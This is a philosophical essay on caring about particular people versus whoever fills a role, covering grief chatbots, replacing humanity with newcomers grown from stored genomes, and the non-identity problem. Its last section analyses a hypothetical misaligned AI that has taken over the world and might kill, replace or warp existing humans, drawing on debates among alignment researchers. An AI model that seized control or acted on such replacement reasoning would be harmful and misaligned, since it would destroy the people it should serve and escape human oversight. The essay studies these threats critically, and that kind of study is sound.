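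Iglesias and colleagues' main example is a novelist with Alzheimer's disease who has written four-fifths of her last book. She trains a model on her work, gives it a detailed outline of the ending, and asks her spouse to run it after she dies. If it produces an ending she would have endorsed, they think she has in a sense finished the novel, though in a second-best way. That would give her what she wanted if she wanted the book to exist and to end as she had planned, though a gifted friend who followed the outline could do the same. But nothing done after her death could satisfy a wish to write it herself.

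The aim of looking after people can be de re without requiring that Ruth survive. Suppose she wanted Omar, and nobody else, to have someone to talk to after she died. A chatbot could fulfil that wish completely, since the wish is about him. Whether chatbots actually help bereaved people is a separate question. Eugenia Kuyda, who made one from a dead friend's messages, found it "sort of therapeutic", and James Vlahos likes that his "Dadbot" makes his late father more present. But both of them built their own chatbots, and Campbell and colleagues expect the effects to vary widely from user to user. *I Contain Multitudes*, a reply to Iglesias and colleagues, distinguishes duplicates that serve as a family heirloom, a research archive, a public legacy or a surrogate that carries on a project, each of which would need its own training and rules.

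Karpus and Strasser go further, using Parfit's idea that psychological connectedness comes in degrees to argue that a replica might extend Ruth herself a little. If a replica's behaviour depends on Ruth's beliefs and tastes because they were hers, then some of what made her Ruth is present in it. They call this a "sliver" of personhood and say it is not enough for the person to continue. They also leave open whether an unconscious program can be psychologically connected to anyone. If it can't, it might still carry Ruth's outlook to living people who sincerely adopt it, as a book can. Unlike most books, a chatbot has makers who deliberately put in as much about her as they can collect.

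On this account Omar's wish that Ruth should live is still unfulfilled, but he may also have wanted something of her to last. That wish is partly de re, because the opinions that last have to come from Ruth. A stranger who happened to share them all would not satisfy it. The wish is de dicto about who or what carries the opinions, just as the collector wants a guitar that Hendrix played and does not mind which. The chatbot is therefore only one of many candidates, and perhaps not the best. Omar himself is another, since he took half his opinions from his sister, and he certainly believes them, while the program may not.

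## New people made after the old ones are gone

Omar may preserve some of Ruth's opinions, but he will die too. Suppose everyone now alive dies and no descendants survive. A vault still holds the genomes of several million people as data, along with libraries, films and recorded lessons. Three centuries later, machines in the vault build DNA from the data, grow embryos in artificial wombs, and raise the children to speak Hindi and Portuguese, play football and argue about novels. Nobody can do this today. The new people are healthier than we are and at least as happy. One of them, Mei, has exactly the same genome as Ruth.

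Ines died with everybody else, but her wish for flourishing humans, whoever they were, has apparently come true.

### Why none of the dead come back

The theories that conflict over an emulation of Ruth's brain all imply that Mei is not Ruth. Mei is a different organism. She has none of Ruth's memories or intentions, so no psychological continuity links them, and on Parfit's view Ruth's relation to Mei contains nothing that matters in survival. An identical twin would also have had Ruth's genome, but nobody would have comforted her brother Omar by telling him that Ruth lived on in the twin.

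Kripke's thesis about origins goes further and implies that Mei could not even have been Ruth. He asks whether Queen Elizabeth II might have had different parents. It is easy to imagine her growing up poor and never becoming queen. It is also easy to imagine President Truman and his wife having a daughter who looked just like her and somehow ended up on the British throne. But Kripke thinks this daughter would have been another woman, because nobody who came from a different egg and sperm could have been Elizabeth. Philosophers call this the *necessity of origin*. For objects such as tables, he sketches an argument in a footnote:

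1. A carpenter makes table B from one block of wood. He could also have made a second table, D, from another block.
2. If he had made both, B and D would have been two different tables.
3. Things that are distinct are distinct in every possible situation.
4. So D would not have been B even if the carpenter had left the first block alone and made only D.

The argument assumes that the second block would have yielded the same table, D, whether or not the carpenter also used the first. Someone who agrees with Nozick that identity can depend on what else exists might deny this.

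We hardly need Kripke's thesis to show that Mei and Ruth are different people, since Ruth had been dead for three centuries when Mei's life began and only a copied text connects them. The thesis matters more for people who never come to exist. If the machines had used another genome on the day they made Mei, somebody else would have lived in her place, rather than Mei living with a different body.

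### Better for "my child"

What Parfit called the *non-identity problem* arises when a different choice would have led to a different person being born. In *Reasons and Persons*, he describes a fourteen-year-old girl who decides to have a baby and, because she is so young, gives the child a bad start in life. If she waited several years, she would have a different child, from another egg and sperm, and could give that child a better start. Suppose we can measure how well a whole life goes, and that any life that scores above zero is worth living.

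| | The child she could have now | The child she could have later |
|---|---|---|
| She has a baby now | 50 | never exists |
| She waits | never exists | 80 |

Suppose a woman could have a baby now, and that child would have a life worth 50 but would never exist if she waited. People want to tell her that having a baby now would be worse for her child, but it is hard to say who would have a complaint. The same problem arises if the machines in the vault can either start making people at once, on poisoned soil, or wait a century for the soil to recover.

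Parfit thought it made no moral difference whether the worse-off people would be the same individuals as the better-off people. He imagined two medical programmes, with money for only one. Under the first, doctors test pregnant women and cure a condition that would handicap the children they are carrying. Under the second, doctors warn women with a temporary disorder to postpone conception for two months, after which they will have different, healthy children. Each programme would lead to a thousand more healthy children a year in place of handicapped ones. Only the first helps children who would otherwise have been handicapped, but Parfit judged the two equally worthwhile.

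In *Voices from another world*, Hare (2007) looked for a sense in which the girl's critics are right. Here c(w) is whoever is her child in outcome w, and W(p, w) is how well person p's life goes in w.

- Waiting is better for her child de re if W(c(wait), wait) is greater than W(c(wait), now). The second term is missing, because the later child does not exist if she has a baby now.
- Waiting is better for her child de dicto if W(c(wait), wait) is greater than W(c(now), now). It is, since 80 is greater than 50.

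Hare argues that decent people already care about others in the de dicto sense, in reply to the suspicion that it is a grammatical trick nobody ought to care about. He imagines a safety officer whose job is to make road accidents less harmful. Her new regulation works, and over the next year accident victims arrive in hospital with milder injuries than earlier victims had. But the regulation also shifts everybody's journeys by a few seconds, so different people have the accidents. Many of the injured would not have crashed without it. If the officer cared about accident victims only de re, she would have to regard those patients as people she had harmed. It seems much more sensible for her to think that she has helped accident victims, whoever they turned out to be.

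Parents-to-be think the same way. A woman who gives up smoking before she tries to conceive is doing it for her child, although there is no child yet and giving up may well change which child she has. According to *Existence*, a discussion of both philosophers, David Velleman also thinks that attending to one's children de dicto helps with the non-identity problem.

Hare defends de dicto concern in addition to de re concern. A man who leaves his wife for a more cheerful woman has made things better for "my wife" de dicto, and he deserves no credit for it. "The people on Earth" are likewise better off de dicto once Mei's generation has replaced Ruth's. The man's case differs from that of the fourteen-year-old girl because he already had a wife, while she does not yet have a child. If Kaplan was right about what it takes to have a particular person in mind, de dicto concern may be the only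 kind anyone can have for people who do not yet exist. But the people whom the newcomers replace did exist, and other people cared about them.

### Whether a new life makes up for an old one

Suppose we have to choose between two futures. In one, the eight billion people alive now live out their lives and nobody follows them. In the other, they all die painlessly today, and eight billion new people eventually live for eighty years each. Assume that people alive now have forty years left on average, and that every year of life is worth one unit.

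| | Present people, from today | Newcomers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present people live on, nobody follows | 320 billion | 0 | 320 billion |
| Present people die today, newcomers follow | 0 | 640 billion | 640 billion |

Of the two futures, total utilitarianism, on which we should produce the largest sum of welfare, favours the one in which everybody is killed. A third future, in which people live on and have children as usual, would presumably beat both. Chappell's *Value Receptacles* quotes Peter Singer's description of the attitude behind this verdict, which is that people are like containers, and breaking one does not matter as long as the contents can go into another without spilling.

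Chappell is a utilitarian who thinks the theory can avoid this. He first suggests that death not only prevents future good experiences but also thwarts the plans and projects of the person who dies, which a utilitarian can count as bad in its own right. This handles his case, in which somebody dies in her prime and a marginally happier substitute takes her place, but it works less well for our table. For the second future to be worse, the thwarting has to add more than 40 units of harm per person, which is more than the harm of losing forty good years. With ten times as many newcomers, it would have to add more than 760, and enough newcomers would outweigh any fixed figure.

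Chappell's main reply is about what a utilitarian desires rather than how she calculates total welfare. He imagines Connie, who has two poison victims in front of her and enough antidote for one. Connie sees that the total will be the same whichever she saves, and she feels indifferent, as if choosing between a twenty-dollar bill and two tens. Chappell agrees with the critics that something is badly wrong with her. Her only desire is for as much welfare as possible, and she treats each victim only as a way of satisfying it. A better utilitarian has a separate desire for each person's welfare. She also finds the reasons for saving each victim equally strong, but she feels torn, and whichever victim she saves, she regrets the other's death for that person's sake. Chappell calls the resulting theory *token-pluralistic* because it treats each person's welfare as a distinct good rather than as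 part of a single good.

*Constitutive Instrumentality* (Chappell 2018) reports Seth Lazar's objection that nobody could hold the view Chappell attributes to Connie. According to the objection, total welfare is just everybody's welfare taken together, so anyone who values the total for its own sake must also value the parts for their own sake. But *Value Receptacles* already contains a plausible counterexample. If someone is offered a massage of either foot, and both would be equally pleasant, she doesn't care which foot is massaged. She wants pleasure, and pleasure in the left foot is only one way to get it, even though her total pleasure consists entirely of such particular pleasures.

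In this report's terms, Chappell's utilitarian has de re care. His later essay, *Separate people have independent value*, says that she feels a different loss depending on which individual is harmed. Ines, by contrast, would have lost nothing when Mei took Ruth's place. But the utilitarian might still make the same choice as Ines. The textbook chapter *separateness of persons* gives the example of an art lover who may value every painting she owns and still smother a fire with one of them to save five others. Faced with the choice in our table, the token-pluralist utilitarian would grieve separately for each of eight billion people, but she would still choose the newcomers unless she gave extra weight to people who already exist.

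Chappell thinks respect for the separateness of persons does not require a utilitarian to give existing people extra weight, but that there may be other reasons to do so. He does concede that newcomers differ from existing people in one way. A utilitarian who has never heard of Harry cannot have a desire about him in particular, but her general desire for the welfare of people unknown to her stands in for the one she would form if she knew about him. No desire can stand in for one about Mei in this way before she exists because, Chappell says, there is no particular person to know about. We can want someone like her to exist, but for the sake of the world rather than for hers.

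This may lead some people to put Ruth first, since we can deny Mei existence without letting her down. Singer tried to reach a similar result for persons while accepting that animals without self-awareness are replaceable. He compared an unsatisfied preference to a debt. Satisfying the preference clears the debt but leaves no profit, so a new person's satisfied preferences cannot make up for the preferences that Ruth's death left unsatisfied. McMahan (2025) argues in *Are animals* that this "debit view" is untenable. One well-known difficulty is that if satisfied preferences never yield a profit, the best world would seem to be one in which nobody has any preferences, and we should be sorry that Mei exists.

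### Keeping what is already here

The political philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011), in *Rescuing conservatism*, defended a bias in favour of keeping valuable things that exist, even when we could replace them with something more valuable. A thing may be precious to someone because of its place in her life, but Cohen thought we could also value it as the particular valuable thing it is. He added, more briefly, that we should accept some things as given instead of shaping everything to suit ourselves. A large enough improvement can outweigh the bias, according to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews of *Finding Oneself in the Other*, the book in which the essay reappeared.

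In Cohen's central argument, we can have a slightly better statue only by destroying a fine one that already exists. If we make the exchange happily, Cohen says, we treat the old statue as having been a mere "vessel of aesthetic value". We cared about its beauty and not about the statue itself. But a thing that is valuable in itself should not be treated merely as a container for value. If the argument works for statues, it should work at least as well for eight billion people, and it would explain what is wrong with exchanging them for slightly happier ones.

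Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, accepts that we should care about the valuable thing and not only about its value, but denies that Cohen's conclusion follows. If you lost a dress that had belonged to Princess Diana in acquiring another of her dresses, it isn't obvious that you would have much to regret, even if you valued the first dress for its own sake. Cohen needs a further reason why respect for a thing requires us to preserve it, and Nebel does not find one.

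The principle also applies to too many things. A pleasant sensation is good in itself, but nobody has reason to hold on to one when a better one is available, and we have no reason to make sandcastles last for ever. Cohen's conservatism also always gives priority to whatever exists at the moment. Nebel supposes that we find a forged second book of Aristotle's *Poetics*, valuable in its own way, and can recover the lost original only by destroying the forgery. Cohen's principle gives us reason to keep the forgery. By the same reasoning, it protects Ruth's generation until they are dead and Mei's from then on. That seems right for Mei, since she is a person rather than a forgery, but the principle involves no particular loyalty to the people who died.

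Consequentialists reply differently. According to Sass (2021), in *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism*, they can explain many of Cohen's examples by counting a thing's historical significance as part of its value. A replacement with no history is then worth less than it appeared, and someone who chooses the old statue is choosing the better one. Quigley (2024), in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment*, bases the reason to keep existing things on people's attachment to what makes up their lives, and on the hurt of breaking that attachment. Even if this works for statues, it gives little reason to prevent a catastrophe that kills everybody at the same moment, since nobody would remain to be hurt.

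Nebel himself suggests that we have reason to preserve something worth caring about for its own sake when, and because, its preservation is good for it. Another forty years would be good for Ruth. Many philosophers think that coming into existence could not have been better for Mei than never existing, because if she had never existed there would have been nobody for whom that was worse. If they are right, concern for people's own good gives us a reason to keep Ruth alive but no reason to make Mei. This asymmetry depends on a disputed claim about existence, but Nebel's proposal improves on Cohen's argument because it explains why the loss is a loss to Ruth.

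### Humanity as a lineage

All this assumes that people die early. Suppose instead that everyone becomes infertile and lives to a comfortable old age. Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die whether or not humanity goes extinct, and that the key difference seems to be whether others survive them. If we care only about how things go for the people now alive, it is hard to see why this end should trouble us, apart from any distress it causes them. Some philosophers accept that. They hold what Torres (2025), in *If Artificial Superintelligence Were to Cause Our Extinction*, calls an equivalence view, on which extinction is bad only if something about how it happens is bad. On a further-loss view, it also matters that humanity is gone.

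Samuel Scheffler thinks nearly everybody would be troubled by a world like the one in P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, where no woman has had a baby for a generation. Nobody in such a world dies sooner than usual, yet Scheffler expects people would lose heart in much of what they do, from cancer research to writing novels. In *Death and the Afterlife*, an extract printed in Boston Review, he concludes that in a specific sense our own survival matters less to us than the survival of the human race.

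People in the infertile world miss a continuation of *this* humanity, which has existed for some three hundred thousand years and includes them. This concern is odd by the standards used so far. It cannot be about particular future people, since nobody knows who they will be, and it does not seem to be satisfied by just any intelligent beings.

Biology offers a model for such a thing. In the 1970s, the biologist Michael Ghiselin and the philosopher David Hull argued that a species is an individual, like a firm or a family, rather than a kind, like gold. Anything with atomic number 79 is gold, wherever it came from, so if every atom of gold vanished and new ones formed later, there would be gold again. A species has a beginning, a location and an end, and organisms belong to it by descent rather than by having certain traits, so a horse must come from horses. Hull thought that if animals exactly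 like some extinct pterodactyl evolved again, they would be a new species.

If Ghiselin and Hull are right, we can care de re about humanity without caring de re about any human. The logic is the same as in Quine's example of the sloop, with a lineage in place of the boat:

∃l (l is the human lineage ∧ Ines wishes that ∃x (x belongs to l ∧ x flourishes))

The wish is about a particular lineage, but it can be satisfied by any person in that lineage. Similarly, the collector wanted a guitar that had belonged to Hendrix, and any of his guitars would have satisfied that wish.

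Johann Frick holds that humanity is valuable for its own sake, because of its sense of history and its capacities for language, moral thought, art and science. He wants to explain why we should keep humanity going without implying that we should make as many people as possible. He points out that we can cherish and protect a thing without wanting more instances of it. Finneron-Burns, in *‘Humanity’*, argues that this confuses humanity with individual humans. We could fully cherish each human and still let humanity die out, but cherishing humanity requires new humans, because the existing ones die. She compares humanity to a forest. Someone who wants to keep a forest need not plant others, but must go on replacing the trees in this one. The comparison seems to help Frick, since he can say that we need only enough new people to keep humanity going, though how many that is remains vague.

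People may care about more in a lineage than descent. Finneron-Burns reports that Frick imagines human generations that follow one another but each start from scratch, knowing nothing of those before. The species survives, but he thinks much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost. Mei's generation is close to the reverse, because its members know Shakespeare and the rules of cricket but nobody gave birth to them.

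Whether the new people belong to the human lineage depends partly on what the vault contained. If it held frozen embryos, the line of descent never broke. Embryos frozen for about thirty years have already grown into healthy babies, and nobody doubts that they belong to their families. Frozen body cells are a harder case. In 2003 researchers in Spain cloned a bucardo, a Pyrenean wild goat, from skin cells of the last one, which had died three years before. The kid lived for only a few minutes. People sometimes say that the bucardo went extinct twice, which would be true only if the clone had brought back the same subspecies.

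Mei was made from data alone, so Hull might say that she was not born of humans at all. But every letter of her genome is what it is because of Ruth's, much as a portrait of Caesar that has been recopied many times is still a portrait of Caesar. Biologists haven't had to decide whether descent can pass through data. Someone who cares about the lineage may care less about the answer than about the three hundred years when nobody was alive to hand anything on.

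### Three populations

We can distinguish the three objects of care by comparing Mei's generation with our own descendants and with human-like beings who evolve on a distant planet and have no connection to us. We assume that all three populations flourish, but that present people live out their lives only in the case of our descendants.

| What happens | Care about the people now alive | Care about the human lineage | Care about the kind |
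|---|---|---|---|
| Generations succeed one another as usual | Satisfied as far as a normal lifespan allows | Satisfied | Satisfied |
| Everyone dies early; newcomers grow from stored genomes | Not satisfied | Satisfied if descent through stored material counts, though with a gap | Satisfied |
| Everyone dies early; unrelated human-like beings flourish elsewhere | Not satisfied | Not satisfied | Satisfied, if having the right traits is enough to be human |

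Within a hundred and thirty years, ordinary succession will also replace everyone now alive, and few of us regard this as a catastrophe on the scale of the second row. We know neither the newcomers in that row nor our own great-grandchildren. The first column differs between the two rows because of what happens to present people before the new people arrive. If present people all lived to old age in the second row, the concern in the first column would be as well satisfied there as in the first row.

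Scheffler's reasons for wanting humanity to continue lead to different conclusions about the second row. If a cancer researcher needs future people because her work must eventually benefit somebody, a gap of three centuries only delays the benefit, and the strangers on the distant planet would serve her purpose nearly as well if they had the same disease and could read her papers. Metz (2016), in *Reasons of Meaning to Abhor the End of the Human Race*, argues that our attachment to humanity matters, rather than our contribution to it. That attachment is harder to extend to the strangers, and it extends to Mei only if she is one of us.

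Some writers on extinction draw the boundary more broadly. Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord both count some future beings outside our species as humanity, and Bostrom includes any intelligent life that originates on Earth. Finneron-Burns requires human bodies as well as reason, culture and flourishing. She suggests that it may matter to us, though not to the universe, that our own kind are the ones who reason, have culture and flourish. Sauchelli, in *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, replies that this appeal to kinship must be justified before it can guide policy. He considers extending "us" to organisms of other species that are properly related to *Homo sapiens*, by ancestry and perhaps also by carrying on our culture. On this view, Mei would very likely qualify, but the beings on the distant planet would not, even if they were physically indistinguishable from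 her.

If Hull is right, those beings are not members of *Homo sapiens* either, and a wish for humans to flourish, taken strictly, is a wish about the lineage. Ines may have meant something looser. She could find out by imagining that she learns, while still alive, that a planet of such beings already exists and is doing well. If she would then care much less whether anyone on Earth had children, she wanted the kind to flourish. If she would be delighted for them but just as worried about Earth, she wanted this lineage to continue.

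## An AI with a slight concern for humans

It makes little difference to anyone else whether Ines cares about the human lineage or only about beings like us, because she has no power over either. Suppose instead that a misaligned AI has taken over the world, and nobody can stop it from using the Earth as it likes. It wants nearly all the matter and energy within reach for some purpose unrelated to people. But it also gives humans a tiny weight, perhaps a billionth of the weight it gives everything else. Ruth, Omar, Ines and eight billion other people are alive, and their presence interferes with its plans.

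Most discussion of this case is about how small the weight could be and still save us. What the weight is on matters at least as much. "It cares slightly about humans" could mean any of the three wishes we started with:

- (a) The AI wishes of Ruth, of Omar and of every other living person that they flourish. No plan that kills them can fulfil this.
- (b) The AI wishes that there be flourishing humans. It can use up the Earth first and grow some humans afterwards, wherever is convenient.
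- (c) The AI wishes that whatever humans there are flourish. The cheapest way to fulfil this is to have no humans at all.

Under (b), a stronger concern for humans would not protect anyone now alive. If the AI could make people who flourish on less food and space than Ruth needs, caring more would give it more reason to replace her.

If the AI gives humans no weight at all, their outlook is worse. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Yudkowsky explains why an AI wouldn't spare Earth just because doing so would take little of its energy. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would lose about 4.5 parts in ten billion of its energy by leaving a gap for the Earth's sunlight. The same fraction of Bernard Arnault's $170 billion fortune is about $77, but he won't send you $77 just because he would hardly miss it. He would spend it on something he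 wanted. Likewise, the AI would leave the gap only if it cared about something that lives on Earth and needs sunlight. Even that might not save Ruth. If the AI is fond of humans in the way that some people are fond of tulips, it could close the gap and grow a few new humans under artificial light.

### Actual cows

In 2023 Christiano challenged Soares on this tiny weight. He said that humans care a little about weak creatures, and not only about how they look. For example, we care slightly that actual cows get what they want. If we only liked the sight of cows in a field, purpose-made cow-shaped objects might suit us better. We kill cows for meat, but we would not kill them for an arbitrarily small gain. Christiano thinks humanity would spend far more than a millionth of its resources on the wishes of whatever weak creatures exist. He called this "kindness", for want of a better word. Humans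 are the only intelligent species we have observed, and they have it, so he found it odd to be confident that an AI would give such wishes a weight of less than a trillionth.

An AI might spare humanity if it were willing to give up even a trillionth of its resources to do so. In the discussion under *But why would the AI kill us?*, Christiano guessed that killing everyone would gain an AI between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. Most of that gain would come from not having to slow down to keep the Earth habitable, a delay he thought would be closer to a month than a year. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and he pointed out that people would give up more than that to treat fictional characters well, or to respect gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He still put the chance that a takeover would kill billions at about 50 percent, mainly because AIs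 might kill people while fighting humans or one another.

Christiano's kindness is none of the three wishes. It differs from (b) because a better herd would not satisfy it, and from (c) because an empty field would not either. It also doesn't begin with a list of names, as (a) does. It is a rule about whoever exists. With Hx for "x is human" and Fx for "x flourishes", as before, we can compare it with (c):

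- (c) The AI wishes that ∀x (Hx → Fx).
- (d) ∀x (x exists now → the AI wishes that x get what x wants).

In (d), "every" stands outside the wish, just as "there is" stood outside the wish for a certain sloop, so the AI has a separate wish about each existing creature. If somebody else had been born instead of Ruth, the AI would have had a wish about that person, so the rule does not favour Ruth. But Ruth was born, and replacing her with Mei would leave the AI's wish about Ruth unfulfilled.

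A doctor in an emergency department follows a rule like this when she treats whoever comes in. But once Omar has come in with a broken leg, she can't do her job by sending him away and admitting someone uninjured. Hare's safety officer could reasonably care about accident victims de dicto because nobody had crashed yet, whereas the doctor meets victims after the accident, when it is settled who they are.

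So Ruth does not need the AI to love her. If she had never existed, the AI would have cared just as much about whoever lived instead, while Omar would not have transferred his affection to another woman. That difference would matter if she wanted the AI to love her as a brother does, but it doesn't affect whether she lives. The AI might even find it easier than we do to have each person in mind. If de re care requires the vivid conception that Kaplan demands, no human can care in that way about eight billion strangers, but an AI that can read everybody's letters perhaps could.

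### Teaching fish about friendship

Under the rule, the AI has to give Ruth what she wants, but it could make that easier by changing what she wants. Soares's reply to Christiano was largely about gaps like this.

Soares doubted that even humans are kind in Christiano's sense. He might spend five dollars to satisfy the preferences of every fish, but not if the same five dollars could satisfy them in a way that eventually led the fish to rise above their condition and learn the meaning of friendship. Even a cheap option can be passed over for a better one at the same price. He guessed that if we met a young alien civilisation, we would teach the aliens about friendship and not simply grant their wishes. On this view, we do care about actual fish, but we also have a strong urge to improve them.

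Soares also thought that "satisfying the preferences of weak agents" could mean too many things. An AI might grant everyone's wishes, and only the most careful people would survive them. It might judge preferences by what people say, what they do, or what they would want if they were wiser. He asked what such an AI would do with a baby, and whether it would let the baby grow up.

Christiano replied with a story about another weak species, who have heard that humans are coming and wonder whether we will murder them. One of them thinks we will probably leave them alone, since we have nothing to gain and seem to care a tiny bit. Another is certain that we will have such firm views about their society that our help will be as bad as murder. Christiano thought the second was wrong about us, because normal people who saw that the creatures hated their help would try to help in some other way. Some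 utilitarians might not, but he thought most people's idea of kindness includes autonomy. He also didn't think anyone had to work out what the creatures would want after ideal reflection just to avoid killing them.

Soares answered that the creatures might not hate it. They might agree to each step and still reach an outcome they would never have agreed to. He noted that teenagers often have foolish philosophies, and that some would commit to them permanently if they could. This is a good reply, because asking people's permission at every step would not prevent that outcome. But the outcome may not be as bad as death. If Ruth consents to a hundred small changes over fifty years, most theories of identity imply that she still exists at the end, so the AI has kept her alive, though it has perhaps failed to make her flourish.

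By the end of the exchange, Soares had moved somewhat towards Christiano's view. He now thought it more likely that a misaligned AI would keep existing people and warp them in some direction it preferred, instead of killing them. He thought Christiano's argument could plausibly raise the chance that an AI's drives would include preferences about existing agents to at least one in a thousand, and he wasn't sure where he would end up. The concession is partial, but it bears on what the AI would care about, because an AI that warps Ruth has some concern for the people who already exist.

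In a comment on his own essay, Soares wrote that an AI was moderately likely to care a tiny bit about "something kinda like humans". If it then built an optimized facsimile of humanity, he would not count that as sparing us. He compared this to people who want to preserve the natural environment but also to end the suffering of wild animals and adjust the scenery to their taste. What they preserve might be closer to a copy of nature than to nature.

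The facsimile could fulfil a wish like (b), with "human" replaced by whatever the AI has in place of that concept. It might not fulfil (b) itself if the new creatures are too unlike us to count as human. A planet of warped people and a planet of facsimiles might look the same to a visitor a thousand years later, with cheerful and slightly odd inhabitants on both, but Ruth could be among them only on the first.

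### Whether the concern would last

Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, the online forum where much of this exchange took place, had a different doubt. He thought an AI might start out with something like concern for existing beings, but he expected that concern not to last once the AI became far more powerful and reflected on what it valued. He was reasoning from his own case, since he thought that after enough reflection he would probably give no special consideration to the beings who happened to be alive in 2022, compared with others who could have been alive and seemed to him more worth caring about.

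He also suggested that if an AI did care about something human-like, it might care about an idealized human that appealed to it more than any real person could. For a language model, he speculated, this might be a mind much better than ours at producing internet text. The AI might call such a creature human, but Habryka doubted that he would.

Christiano took this to mean that people who thought long enough would want to destroy existing creatures and replace them with something better. He called the attitude "utilitarian", and then, more charitably, "impartial" between creatures who exist and creatures who don't exist yet, and thought it was very rare outside utilitarianism. Habryka objected that he was not describing a decision to sacrifice anybody. He compared Christiano to someone from a pre-modern society who finds it strange that future people will do nothing for the gods in the sky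 or for the spirits that make plants grow. We stopped thinking in those terms without becoming hard-hearted towards the gods, and Habryka expected that we would similarly stop thinking in terms of "existing", "agent" and "preference".

The comparison is not entirely convincing. People stopped making offerings to the gods because they no longer believed in them, but reflection won't reveal that Ruth doesn't exist. It might instead undermine the idea that it matters whether someone is Ruth or only continuous with her, as Parfit thought it should. Habryka mentions that ordinary concern for one's own future might break down once people can copy themselves and edit their memories. But Parfit's argument would only justify accepting a replica with Ruth's memories and character in her place, not an idealized stranger. To accept the stranger, the AI would also have to believe that possible people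 have as strong a claim as actual ones, which is the moral view Christiano identified. Reflection would have to remove the bias in favour of what already exists that Cohen defended, and neither Habryka nor Christiano can show whether it would.

Greenblatt thought Habryka's view implied that most humans, on reflection, would let humanity die out to free resources for other uses, which he found implausible. He accepted that he might choose to end some of his own copies for the sake of something better, but partly because he would agree to it now. He expected that he would still want to keep people alive if they objected to ceasing to exist, and that many other humans and aliens would too.

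The same disagreement came up in the comments on Greenblatt's later essay, *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. One commenter calculated that if the matter needed to keep one person minimally comfortable for a second were made into a computer near the physical limits, it could do as much computation in that second as all of today's computers would do in about three billion years. Another was half persuaded, applied the reasoning to himself, and concluded that on reflection he might prefer a universe without biological humans. Greenblatt asked whether humans would really do something as bad as killing to a planet of aliens who didn't want to become computers.

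A commenter answered with a harder case, in which the inhabitants of some planet believe that the best possible future is to build a machine that will turn them all, including their children, into paperclips. They would strongly object to anyone who tried to stop them. The commenter predicted that a large faction of humanity would demand intervention by force.

That seems likely, and it counts against Christiano's exact wording, because the faction would be overriding what the creatures want. But the faction would be trying to save those particular children. Nobody would propose letting the machine run and raising other children somewhere else. The example suggests that people care about what is good for existing beings as well as what those beings want, and that the two can conflict. It does not suggest that people would replace existing beings with better ones.

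### Protected by being here already

A commenter on Soares's essay argued that humans could survive even if the AI had no particular interest in them. The commenter thought an AI with messy values, loosely inspired by human culture, would probably respect the boundaries of *moral patients*, meaning beings whose interests count for their own sake. These values would protect octopus people just as well as humans. They would give the AI no reason to create humans if none existed, but since humans are already here, the AI would leave them alone, though perhaps with only a virtual world in a tiny corner of the universe.

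Later in the debate, Vladimir Nesov made a related proposal, which was to treat strict non-intervention as a first approximation to kindness. The AI would treat a person and her surroundings as a closed process, give it some computing power, and let it run. The hard part would be deciding which outside influences the AI could let in without corrupting the person. Nesov thought satisfying preferences was the wrong way to frame this, because it encourages an AI to keep intervening until it has captured all the available value.

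Respect for boundaries is another rule about whoever exists, but the rule is "leave x alone" instead of "give x what x wants". It also forbids replacement, because every boundary belongs to someone, and the AI can't respect Ruth's boundary by removing Ruth. It forbids the slow warping that worried Soares as well. But it would not lead the AI to cure Ruth's illnesses, and if humanity died out from causes of its own, it would give the AI no reason to bring humanity back. How far a person's boundary extends is also unclear. If it stops at her skin, an AI could surround the Sun with collectors without violating anyone's boundary.

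Greenblatt distinguishes more generally between caring only about the final arrangement of matter and caring about something else as well. He thinks an AI that cared only about the final arrangement would not keep humans alive, since it would give no weight to our having used the matter first. But people often have other motives. He doubts that even fairly utilitarian people would kill everyone on Earth to gain an extra galaxy.

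An AI of the first kind could still want the final arrangement to include humans. But suppose it could either keep Ruth alive or kill her and build an exact replica later. If everything else ended up the same, the final arrangements would be exactly alike, and the AI would have no reason to prefer either plan. Such an AI can have a wish like (b), but it cannot care de re about anyone, because Ruth and her replica differ only in their pasts. An AI that cares how it treats existing beings will distinguish the plans, since one of them involves killing Ruth.

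An AI that cares only that something fits the description of a human could also settle for crude substitutes. Another commenter on Greenblatt's notes asked whether an AI might satisfy a preference about humans with something fake, as a plush toy can satisfy a wish for a pet. A reader of the same notes on another site expected that if any goal about humans survived in an AI that had taken over, it would nearly always lead to crude simulated people who praised the AI's work all day. Both outcomes require the AI to have a loose concept of a human. A stricter concept would rule out these substitutes but still allow replicas.

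### Keeping people and editing them

Yudkowsky and Soares returned to the subject in the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, they answer "Not in the way that matters". They first distinguish two ways an AI might partly share our values. It might give all of them a low weight and attend to them once it had enough of everything else, or it might have only some of them. They think the second is no reason for hope. For example, an AI with every human value except a liking for novelty might give us the same best day over and over.

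Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that an AI's preferences would affect one another. People who want to preserve nature, for example, would probably remove the mosquitoes that kill children if they could. They might also make larvae that tunnel through living flesh anaesthetise their victims first. An AI that wanted to preserve humans would probably want to change us too, and Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that we would like the results.

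Suppose, they continue, that an AI had millions of small preferences, and that one of these was for "free people getting what they want". It might spend a billionth of the universe on this, and things could still go badly:

- It grants every wish within some budget of energy, until somebody wishes for the end of humanity.
- It keeps people apart so that they can't kill one another, then grants their wishes, and all but the most cautious ruin their own minds or lives.
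- It fulfils people's wishes for cruelty and revenge along with their wishes for love.
- It holds humanity to the values of the 2020s for tens of thousands of years.
- It lets humanity change, but steers the change to suit its own strange tastes.
- It counts nearly all animals equally as people, and builds a paradise for nematodes because they are the most numerous.
- It scans everyone's brain and leaves the emulations alone in a simulated world, where the first to master the system rules for ever.

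Yudkowsky and Soares offer these as illustrations, not predictions, and expect that events would never start down this path. Only one of the readings, the nematode paradise, involves replacement, because it gives the benefit to somebody else. In the others, the AI cares about the existing people but does the wrong thing for them, though this is true of the last case only if the emulations are the people who were scanned. So the list shows that caring about the right individuals is not enough for a good future, but it gives little reason to think that an AI would care about different individuals instead.

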